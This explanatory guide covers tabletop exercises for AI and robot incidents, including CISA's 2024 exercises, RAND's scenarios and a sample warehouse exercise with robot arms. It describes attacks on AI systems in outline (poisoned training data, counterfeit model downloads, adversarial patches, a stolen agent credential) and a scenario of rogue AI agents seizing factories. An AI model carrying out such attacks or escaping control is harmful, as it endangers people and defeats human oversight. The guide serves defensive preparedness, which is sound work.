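# Tabletop exercises for AI and robot incident response

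## What is a tabletop exercise, and what counts as an AI incident?

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which a team works through an invented incident without touching live systems. The participants are the engineers, security staff, managers, lawyers and press officers who would handle a real incident. A facilitator describes a situation, asks what they would do, and then tells them what happens next. Emergency planners have long used the method for floods and fires, and cybersecurity teams adopted it to rehearse break-ins and data theft. Companies and governments now also use it for failures of AI systems, including robots controlled by an AI model, where a wrong output can set a heavy machine moving.

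Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for federal agencies, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Both agencies had other kinds of emergencies in mind.

### Tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) defines a tabletop exercise as discussion only, with no equipment deployed. A session typically lasts two to eight hours, or two to four for senior managers. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the common doctrine for emergency exercises in the United States, likewise classes tabletop exercises as "discussion-based", along with seminars, workshops and games. It separates these from "operations-based" exercises, in which people respond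 in real time. FEMA also advises telling participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". That is sensible, since people who fear blame tend to recite the plan and not admit which parts they haven't read.

In a functional exercise, people carry out their actual tasks under simulated conditions. Grance and colleagues say it can last from several hours to several days. FEMA's functional exercises run in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. FEMA's largest type is the full-scale exercise, which often involves several agencies and has people and vehicles actually travel to a site. Grance and colleagues use "full-scale" more loosely, for a functional exercise that covers every element of a plan. A company that reports a "full-scale" exercise may therefore mean a thorough in-house rehearsal or one in which outside emergency services travelled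 to the site.

The same incident can be rehearsed as a tabletop, functional or full-scale exercise. Suppose a warehouse robot has struck a shelf and injured a worker. In a tabletop exercise, the safety engineer tells the group that she would download the robot's log. In a functional exercise, she tries to download it from a test machine and may discover that her password has expired. In a full-scale exercise, she does this while an ambulance crew treats an actor on the warehouse floor and a government inspector waits for an answer. The tabletop exercise is by far the cheapest of the three and can reveal that nobody knows who is responsible for the log, but it would miss the expired password.

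Grance and colleagues use the word "test" only for a measured check that a system or component works, such as cutting its power. Pressing a robot's emergency stop and timing how long the arm takes to halt is a test. An exercise addresses who may press the button and who may restart the machine afterwards. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow more complex over several years, so that a team settles such questions in discussion before it pays for a rehearsal on the floor.

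### A short example

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort incoming scans by urgency. The facilitator, who leads the discussion, tells the participants that it is nine on a Monday morning and a radiologist has found, at the bottom of the queue, two scans that show bleeding in the brain. The facilitator then asks what they would do. The head of radiology wants to switch the model off. The IT manager objects that 300 scans are waiting and that the staff have not sorted a queue by hand for a year.

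Ten minutes later the facilitator hands out an inject, a piece of new information that arrives at a set moment to force a decision. In this one, the supplier writes that it updated the model on Saturday night. Participants must decide whether the hospital should demand the old version back or first find out whether the update caused the problem. In a second inject, a patient's family has called a newspaper. Only the facilitator knows the ground truth, the full account of what happened. In this exercise, the update changed how the model reads files from one older scanner, and there was no attack.

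FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* also includes a simpler format, in which the scenario stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. The more advanced format uses injects, which are messages that each change the scenario, and the participants' decisions affect what happens next.

During the discussion, a data collector notes what people decide. As soon as it ends, the facilitator and the data collector hold a debrief, or "hotwash", and ask what went well, where people need training and which parts of the plan need changing. In the hospital, they might learn that three people each thought somebody else had the authority to switch the model off. That finding goes in the after-action report, along with the person assigned to fix the problem and a date. Grance and colleagues write only that the plan's coordinator "might" assign such tasks, whereas FEMA treats tracking each correction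 to completion as a separate stage.

### The response cycle

An exercise rehearses a plan, and most organizations' plans for computer incidents descend from a NIST guide first published in 2004. The current version is Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It arranges the work under six headings. Three describe what an organization does all the time:

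- Govern: set the strategy, the policy and the expectations for managing risk.
- Identify: understand the current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.

The other three describe the response itself:

- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on the incident, which includes containment, meaning action that limits harm while the cause is still unknown.
- Recover: restore whatever the incident damaged.

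The 2012 version of the guide instead showed a cycle in which a team finished with one incident, drew its lessons and prepared for the next. Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because it suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and teams often need to share a lesson as soon as they learn it.

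Nelson and colleagues deliberately limit their guide to adverse cybersecurity events, which leaves a gap for AI failures. Each of their seven example incidents involves an attacker. In one that comes close to robotics, an intruder uses stolen credentials to make industrial control systems shut down or destroy physical components. The hospital's misplaced scans fit none of the seven, because the supplier had every right to update its own model.

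### NIST's two categories of AI incident

In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the US government told NIST to bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*.

The category "AI under attack" covers events that, "without lawful authority", jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of systems and information connected with it. The wording comes from a playbook that grew out of exercises the US government held with companies in 2024. Examples include stolen models, poisoned training data and adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a model go wrong.

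"Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the development, use or failure of an AI system where nobody has compromised its security. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon. Malfunction includes invented facts, models that meet a goal as literally stated but not as intended, and operational failures in high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure.

An adversarial patch belongs under "AI under attack" because it is an adversarial input: a printed image designed to cause errors in a vision model. Researchers have measured how much such patches can disrupt a robot's movements. An attacker can stick one to a wall without accessing the network, so it may not trigger the alarms that a security team normally relies on.

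Unexpected motion is robot movement that the people nearby did not command or foresee. Its place in the scheme depends on its cause. Suppose a robot arm swings towards a worker who is loading a tray. If an intruder sent it a command, or someone left an adversarial patch in view of its camera, the event is an attack. If the model mistook the worker's sleeve for the object it was told to pick up, the event is a malfunction. A worn brake could produce the same swing without the AI playing any part, and someone watching from two metres away could not tell these causes apart.

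Raunak and Cihon plan to update cybersecurity practice for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, so the label would determine which guidance applies. A security team that suspects an intruder wants to isolate the machine and preserve all the evidence, while a safety engineer who suspects a fault wants to know whether the other forty robots running the same software are about to do the same thing. Nobody can say in the first hour who is right, so the opening steps of a response plan have to serve both.

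The proposal also treats near misses unevenly. An attack counts as soon as it "imminently jeopardizes" a system, but misuse or a malfunction counts only if it has already caused harm. If a software fault makes the arm swing through empty air, that is not an incident under the working definition. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives a better definition for robots, which includes undesirable or unexpected behaviour that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property". Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies. For exercises, it makes sense to combine the two approaches and define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system malfunctions, or someone attacks or misuses it, and which causes or could soon cause harm.

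### Why an AI failure strains an ordinary plan

Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether AI incidents are any different and whether existing guidance is enough. The difficulty with AI incidents is what the team knows during recovery. Duration alone would not make them different, because recovery from an ordinary cyberattack can also take months.

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to Brennen, because the systems are complicated. A team hit by ransomware knows early on that criminals have locked its files, but after an AI failure it may have to decide whether to keep running the system without knowing why it failed. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, setting out what happens to the system while the team looks for the cause. For the hospital, that could mean a rota of staff who can sort scans by hand.

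The fault may also be hard to reproduce. A vision model's output depends on the exact image it receives, so a change in the light or a few centimetres of camera position can make an error disappear. Some models add deliberate randomness to their outputs, and a supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates. An engineer who reruns the task without seeing the fault has therefore learned very little. Brennen therefore lists procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents among the topics an AI response policy should cover, along with chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and when.

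AI incidents also often have no attacker. Much of an ordinary incident response plan is about finding the intruder, shutting them out and restoring systems from a clean copy. If the model learned the fault during training, that copy has the fault too, so restoring from it brings the fault back.

In 2021, In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI analysed 169 AI incidents that the media had reported between 1988 and 2021. By Brennen's account, 95% were unintentional, which leaves eight or nine with an attacker. The figure is a good reason to rehearse unintentional failures, but a poor estimate of how common attacks are, because a successful attack may go unnoticed and a company that does notice one has little reason to tell a journalist. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and users report too few incidents themselves,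 so any count based on press coverage depends on what journalists choose to cover. The In-Q-Tel sample also ends before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which gave attackers a large new class of systems to manipulate.

### How common is rehearsal?

Few organizations practise for AI incidents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals for a report published on 22 September 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that, worldwide, 64% said their organization had run no AI incident exercise, 17% said it included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises, and 8% said it ran AI exercises regularly. The 16% who said their organization planned to start are presumably part of the 64%, since the four shares total more than 100%.

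*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a higher figure, 71%, for all organizations, but Hinton's breakdown shows that this figure is for the 494 European respondents. Mascellino adds that 3% have mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions) for AI incidents and that 30% have not begun to address the matter. Those numbers are probably European too, since other percentages in the article match Hinton's European column. Worldwide, 48% either had no AI incident playbook or did not know whether one existed.

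Neither article quotes ISACA's survey question, and the wording matters because the survey seems to have used "AI incident" broadly. The scenarios Hinton lists are sensitive data leaking through AI systems (24% of AI-related exercises), AI-assisted phishing and fraud (23%), and employees misusing generative AI (21%). In the phishing case, the AI is the criminal's tool, and the victim's own AI systems may be working perfectly. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, calls this role "deceiver" and places it outside NIST's working definition of an attack on AI. An organization could therefore count as having rehearsed an AI incident without ever discussing what to do when its own model fails. The respondents were also security professionals, who may not know what a factory's safety engineers have practised.

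In a separate survey, ISACA (2026) asked more than 3,400 professionals in auditing, security, privacy and related fields about shutting down AI systems, which is closer to the decision that a robot incident would force. Only 12% said their organization had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident.

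## Which AI incidents have governments and companies already rehearsed?

Much of the public information about AI exercises comes from US government agencies and from RAND, a non-profit research institution that advises governments. Their scenarios mostly concern cyberattacks, and the players are usually officials or security executives. In some exercises, players rehearse the technical response, such as finding a tampered model and warning other companies about it. In others, they rehearse what a government should do in a national crisis, or how an AI company should deal with Congress after a disaster. Practising one of these gives a group little practice at the others.

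### The June 2024 exercise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the part of CISA that plans operations with companies, led the session.

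CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* includes the scenario from this first exercise, so other organizations can reuse it. The scenario runs in three modules and involves a poisoned spam filter and a fake model download.

A spam filter learns from messages that people have labelled as wanted or unwanted. An attacker who adds mislabelled examples to that training data can teach the filter to let certain messages through while still blocking other spam. The first sign may be that an employee has opened a fraudulent email, which looks like an ordinary phishing case. Rehearsing this scenario can show whether anyone suspects the filter, and whether the security team knows who maintains it and where its training data came from. The team also has to work out when the poisoning began so that it can restore a version from before then.

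In the fake download scenario, an attacker uploads a counterfeit model to a public website where developers routinely get ready-made models. The counterfeit has a name close to the real one, and a developer who installs it may run the attacker's code inside the company's network. The company can delete its own copy, but it cannot see who else downloaded the file. To find out, it has to ask the website and other possible victims, which means admitting a mistake its lawyers might prefer to keep quiet.

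Government players enter the scenario late without knowing what has happened, so the company players have to brief them from the beginning and decide on the spot which facts they may share. This tests how well companies pass on information, which would not be possible if the officials had followed events from the start. The late entry is also realistic, since an agency often learns of a break-in only when the victim reports it. The design fits CISA's stated objectives for the series, which include exploring opportunities to share information and examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident".

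Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants said an attack on an AI system would need a different playbook from a typical hack. Several of the participating companies, including HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sell security products for AI, so they had a commercial interest in that answer. The claim fits the scenario's poisoned filter better than its fake download, because security teams have dealt with counterfeit software for years, but few have had to decide whether they can still trust a model whose training data an outsider has altered.

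### The September 2024 exercise and the playbook

The companies CISA named as participants in June were mostly technology firms that build, host or secure AI systems. For the second exercise, hosted by the data company Scale AI in September 2024, CISA added critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, which suggests the second was nearly twice the size of the first.

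Players in the second exercise also had a more specific task, which was to test CISA's draft playbook. Open discussions tend to produce general advice, such as "communicate early", while a group with a draft can identify instructions that nobody knows how to follow.

CISA released the final version, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. It tells companies how to voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explains what CISA may do with that information. This focus on who shares information with whom is the clearest influence of the exercises. CISA credits the 150 specialists with shaping the text but does not identify any passage that changed because of them, so outsiders cannot trace a given rule to a specific moment in the exercises.

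The playbook's final title is narrower than its working title, which included the words "Security Incident", and it suits the contents. A hospital or warehouse that follows the playbook would know how to report an attack on its AI system, but would still need its own plan for deciding when to switch the system off. NIST's definition of "AI under attack" is also based on this playbook. CISA promised regular updates, but has since moved the announcement to an archive of pages that may no longer reflect current policy. Anyone building an exercise on the playbook should first check that its contacts and procedures still work.

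### A failure without an attacker

CISA's first scenario starts from an attack, while In-Q-Tel built a role-play around an unintended failure. Brennen describes a 60-minute session in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects deepfakes (fabricated video or audio). Others are relying on the tool to judge whether a video with grave geopolitical consequences is genuine.

The data scientist has learned that the detector is biased in general, but the people using it need an answer about one video, and a biased detector can still be right about that video. The players have to weigh whether to withdraw its verdict, and they have to explain the problem to people who may not have time to learn the statistics behind it.

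In-Q-Tel had also audited a deepfake detector as one of three published case studies, so the scenario presumably draws on weaknesses its staff had seen. In an hour, a group can discover that it has not agreed who makes the decision, but a company would need a longer session to work through a detailed plan.

### AI as the defender

The US Army's second AI tabletop exercise, held on 27 April 2026, concerned AI that worked as intended. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, designed it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 14 senior executives from technology companies attended the half-day exercise at the Pentagon.

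Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* describes the scenario as an Indo-Pacific crisis in which AI agents help fend off continuous cyberattacks. An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. The players discussed how to lure and deceive an enemy's agents and which defensive tasks the Army could eventually fully automate. Afterwards, the Army planned to field and test "two potential units" of such tools, and its cyber command planned trials that might last 30 to 90 days each.

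The executives came from companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which sell AI or cyber defence products, so their advice on where the Army should invest deserves some caution. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the exercise produced no definitive answers about how much freedom a defensive AI should have. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters that the Army was only beginning to work out how to defend the AI it uses.

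The exercise would have included an AI incident in the sense used for robots if, for example, the defensive agent had mistaken a hospital ship's traffic for an attack and cut the ship off. The players would then have had to decide who could overrule the agent, and how quickly, while the real attacks continued.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND has repeated its AI exercises more often than CISA or the Army, which makes it possible to compare groups. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation. The players act as the principals committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

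In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

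What the players wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent was acting alone, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

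A government could hardly prepare to confront China and seek its close cooperation in the same week, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. On a smaller scale, a team facing a swinging robot arm also needs steps that make sense whatever the cause.

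All four groups also wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would have needed a record of the machines in use and help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Some players argued that a shutdown switch would have to be physically part of the machine, since an attacker who controls the software might block a command sent over the network. In the two runs where groups discussed how to introduce such switches, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

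Repeating the scenario brought out points that a single run might have missed. In the second turn, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. Smith and colleagues report only one group noting that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed for this coordination. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and players in both disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

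### What changed between the runs

The make-up of the groups varied a great deal. Smith and colleagues give these numbers of participants:

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
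| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places. Every player in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. RAND also used lessons from earlier runs to make small changes to the scenario and the courses of action it offered, aiming to sharpen the discussion, but Smith and colleagues do not list those changes. If a topic came up in only some of the runs, the difference could be due to the players, the revisions or chance.

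Agreement among such different groups is more informative, but the exercise's design produced part of it. RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and made uncertainty about it one of the decisions for discussion, so every group predictably wanted a faster way to identify attackers. The conflict between the responses is more useful because it shows the harm a wrong guess would do.

Smith and colleagues write that they will need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best. They list the capabilities that players raised or that analysts inferred from the notetakers' records, and say the list is not exhaustive. RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so every group faced the same second turn, however good its advice in the first. The exercise can show what experienced people would worry about, but not whether their plan would have worked or how likely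 such an attack is. RAND chose to emphasize a loss of control over AI because the harm could be very large, while acknowledging that nobody knows how it would happen.

RAND's planned future runs could provide stronger evidence. Some players may have a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or may face the attack with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these groups with the earlier ones would help show whether the tool changes players' decisions, if RAND keeps the rest of the scenario the same.

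### A pandemic and a misused model

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger series in the same format, with 119 participants in ten exercises. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to obtain similar weapons.

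The players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also debated whether a government should restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural outbreak and involves no change to an AI system. This incident counts as misuse under NIST's proposed scheme, and health and intelligence agencies would handle most of the response. An engineer who maintains an AI model would learn little from the exercise about how to contain a faulty one.

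The European exercises focused more on the company behind the model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake.

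In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn, but that would not affect copies of the new model. A change like this is useful in any exercise because a group that has settled on one solution has to find out whether it has another.

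The officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A warehouse that rents its robots could be in the same position, because the supplier holds most of the technical information and has a reason to play down a fault.

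Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on thresholds in advance and build their own capacity to evaluate AI risks. Both proposals follow from what the officials struggled with, but three sessions based on one scenario cannot show how much either would speed up a real response.

### Rehearsing the political fallout

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

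This planning includes working through worst cases, but it focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A company might learn from such an exercise which senators to call and what to offer them, but it would not learn whether an engineer on the night shift can cut off a misbehaving agent's access or whether the logs will still exist the next morning.

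OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" in which they discuss a range of possible scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. That description fits a tabletop exercise, but leaves unclear whether the teams practise stopping a model or only discuss the consequences. Anthropic declined to comment. When a company says it has rehearsed an AI catastrophe, a regulator or customer should ask who took part and what they had to decide.

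FS-ISAC (2024), through which financial firms share information about threats, invited its members to a half-day exercise on 27 October 2024. In the scenario, an attacker uses deepfakes and trading algorithms to undermine public trust in the financial sector. The invitation went to staff who work on AI, investment liquidity and brand reputation. The banks' main task in such a scenario is to keep customers and markets calm.

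### Patches and single robots

None of the published scenarios described above centres on a printed patch or a single moving robot. Robot Insurgency comes closest because it involves hijacked robots and self-driving vehicles, but its players sit in a government meeting and discuss thousands of machines. None of them has to decide whether to walk up to a particular robot and press the button. The spam filter in CISA's scenario can let a dangerous message through, but it cannot injure the person investigating it.

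In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among possible investments in AI security, but did not place them among the ten most important priorities. *AI Security Priorities* also proposes collecting data on real AI incidents, partly so that organizations can check their playbooks against them. This data would also help people who write exercises, because a sceptical plant manager would find a real incident harder to dismiss than an invented one.

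## How is an exercise designed when an AI system may be at fault?

A company that wants to rehearse a fault in its own robots will probably have to write the exercise itself, because the published scenarios don't cover such faults. It can follow the steps that FEMA and ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, set out for any exercise. The AI system mainly changes the scenario. Early evidence has to fit several causes, some of it has to be misleading, and players have to act before anyone knows what went wrong.

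### An invented warehouse

Suppose a company stores truck parts in a warehouse where twelve robot arms move boxes from shelves to packing trays. A vision-language-action model controls all twelve, turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company bought the model from a supplier, which installs updates over the internet and keeps some of the logs. Workers refill the shelves and collect the trays while standing close to the arms. If someone comes too near, an arm's safety system automatically triggers a protective stop. Anyone can also trigger an emergency stop by pressing a button.

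In the exercise, a group of twelve robot arms starts dropping heavy boxes on a Wednesday morning. A worn part usually affects one arm, but a fault in the model may affect all twelve. If the staff stop only one arm that dropped a box, the other eleven keep running the same software.

### Objectives and ground truth

ENISA recommends concentrating on two or three critical processes or systems, since an exercise that tries to test everything gives shallow results. Each objective should name the people responsible and a measure of success. FEMA's sample objective gives a city's staff 15 minutes to alert the public to a spill of hazardous material. Suitable objectives for the warehouse would be:

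- Within ten minutes of a second arm dropping a box, someone with authority decides whether to stop all twelve.
- Before anyone changes the model, the team lists the logs it needs and says who will save each one.
- The team tells staff and customers only about causes for which it has evidence.

None of these requires the team to find the cause of the fault. That could take weeks, so it would be unrealistic in a two-hour session.

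The planners then write the ground truth, a document that FEMA uses to keep the details of a scenario consistent. FEMA lists it as a document for all participants, but sharing it that widely would spoil an exercise in which the cause is meant to be a mystery. In that case, only the facilitator and evaluators should see it.

In the warehouse's ground truth, the packaging changed from matt to glossy film on Monday. On Tuesday night, the supplier replaced version 4.1 of the model with version 4.2, which misjudges the edges of glossy boxes and drops about one in 40. Version 4.1 handles glossy film and version 4.2 handles matt film, so neither change alone would have caused the drops. There was no attacker. Microsoft warns that AI failures can arise from several interacting factors, and that the response must not wait until the cause is certain.

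### Writing the injects

Before writing injects, the planners should list the causes that players might reasonably suspect and check the early evidence against each. If the scenario involves robot arms dropping boxes, the cause could be a worn gripper, a recent update, a new wrapping film or an intruder who has changed the arms' instructions. If the first inject rules out all but one cause, the players are left with an ordinary repair.

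The planners put the injects in an event list. FEMA's version also records who sends each message and who receives it. A short list for the warehouse could look like this:

| Minute | What players learn | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm 7 has dropped a 9-kilogram box. Nobody is hurt. | Stop arm 7 and keep people away from it. |
| 10 | Arm 3, across the hall, has dropped one too. | Name an incident lead, who directs the response and settles disputes, and decide whether to stop all twelve arms. |
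| 25 | A technician finds a worn rubber pad on arm 7's gripper. | Check arm 3's gripper before blaming wear. |
| 40 | The supplier offers to restore the previous version of the model. | Save the logs before accepting. |
| 55 | The sales manager wants the arms running again, because a customer's truck arrives at four. | State the conditions for a restart. |
| 70 | Nine days have passed and the supplier has not found the cause. | Explain how the warehouse will keep shipping orders. |

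A misleading inject should be a true fact that suggests a wrong conclusion, such as a worn pad that has nothing to do with the falling boxes, or a mistake that a character could plausibly make. If the facilitator lies, players will stop trusting everything else they hear. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) includes a sensible ground rule that some reports in the story will be wrong, but the narrator never misleads the players.

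That scenario, from a consultancy that runs exercises for clients, concerns an AI agent that changed hotel bookings without permission. An engineer blames a recent model update. An access log then shows that someone outside the agent's network used its credential almost 90 minutes before the customer request that seemed to trigger the incident. In the warehouse scenario, the update is half of the cause. Planners should vary the update's role between exercises, or regular players will learn to dismiss every update as a false trail.

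The list also needs spare injects in case players miss something. If nobody has stopped arm 7 after five minutes, a spare inject could have a worker reach under it to pick up the broken box.

Here is a badly written inject for minute 40:

> Last night's faulty update is making the arms drop boxes. What do you do?

It presents as fact something that nobody in the warehouse could know yet, and it leaves out the packaging. It also makes the decision too easy, since few people would keep an update that they knew to be faulty. A better version would be:

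> The supplier's support desk emails the maintenance manager. It installed version 4.2 at 23:10 last night, and no other customer has reported a problem. It can restore version 4.1 within five minutes if he agrees.

This message has a sender and a recipient, and it contains only what the sender would know. The offer is tempting but carries a hidden risk, because a hasty change could erase the record of what version 4.2 did. The remark about other customers is true but is weak evidence, since none of them uses the glossy film.

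ENISA recommends a dry run in which the planners go through every inject without the players. A colleague who has not seen the ground truth could attend and say after each inject which cause seems most likely. If the colleague names the right cause at minute 10, the planners have given away too much.

### Preparing the evidence

Players will ask for things that are not on the event list, so the planners need a folder of invented evidence. For the warehouse, it could contain video of the falling boxes, maintenance records, the model's version history, delivery notes for the packaging, and a list of people who logged in to the ordering system. The facilitator should hand over each item only when a player asks for it, and after a realistic delay. If the real company would need the supplier's help to get a file, the players should need it too.

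The delivery notes would point to the new film, but a team may never think to ask for them. In Synergetic Solutions' scenario, the script has the head of engineering request the decisive access log. This keeps the story moving, but the exercise cannot show whether the players would have thought to request the log themselves.

Somebody will probably suggest running arm 3 again to see whether it drops another box. The facilitator can use the ground truth to work out a plausible result. If the arm drops one glossy box in 40 and each attempt is independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is (39/40)^10, or about 78%. The facilitator can therefore report ten successes, and the evaluators can see whether anyone treats this as proof that the arm is safe. The team would need 119 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ten successes after the supplier restores version 4.1 would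 be equally weak evidence that the change had worked.

### Briefing the evaluators

ENISA wants observers to record what players do without influencing it, even when they see a mistake. Before the session, each evaluator should receive the ground truth, the event list and an exact definition of what to count. These measures would suit the warehouse:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Minutes to the first stop order | Time from the first report until someone with authority orders an arm to stop |
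| Minutes to an incident lead | Time from the first report until the players agree on one person |
| Share of requested logs produced | Number of real logs that staff can deliver within a day, divided by the number of logs players requested |
| Wrong causes announced | Number of causes that players present as fact to staff, customers or the press and that conflict with the ground truth |

If the players ask for eight kinds of log and the next day the staff can deliver real examples of five, the team scores 63%. This check matters because people in a discussion often assume that a log exists.

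The evaluators should agree in advance how to treat answers that are partly right. A player who tells customers that the update was the sole cause has announced a wrong cause, even though the update contributed.

A team could score perfectly on the stop measure by stopping every machine at the first sign of trouble, so the evaluators should write down which arms the team stopped and why.

### Running the session and assigning fixes

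*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes In-Q-Tel's deepfake exercise, held at the US National Defense University in September 2023. It took more than 90 minutes and had seven roles, including a data scientist, a lawyer and a deputy director. The bias in the scenario was based on a real test in 2021, when one detection model was six times more likely to mistake a real video for a fake if it showed an East Asian face rather than a White face.

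The officer playing the senior analyst tried to delay the decision so that people could check the tool's verdict. She also wanted everyone to blame the tool rather than her team, which put her in conflict with the data scientist. Then the group learned from an inject that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan was imminent. They decided to go ahead with the intelligence and turned out to be wrong. The time pressure and the dispute over blame would suit the warehouse, where the supplier and the maintenance manager each have a reason to suspect the other's equipment.

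The facilitator can slow down or speed up the injects but should not steer the players towards the right answer. She should leave plenty of time for the debrief. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, found that their trainees consistently wanted more debriefing time than the schedule allowed. Half an hour seems a reasonable minimum for a two-hour session.

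The facilitator reveals the ground truth at the start of the debrief. The group then compares what people believed at each inject with the evidence they had at the time, to see whether correct guesses were luck.

Each fix in the after-action report should be specific enough for someone to check. "Improve contact with the supplier" is too vague. A usable entry would be "The maintenance manager will get the supplier to agree, by 31 January, to keep the robot arms' logs for 90 days."

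### Testing the short-term containment plan

The short-term containment plan that Brennen recommends covers the weeks in which nobody yet knows the cause. For the warehouse, it should answer at least these questions:

- Who may stop one arm, and who may stop all twelve?
- How many people does the warehouse need to pick orders by hand, and how many orders can they ship in a day?
- May the arms run on an older version of the model, and at what speed and with what weights?
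- What evidence does the company need before it returns to normal operation?

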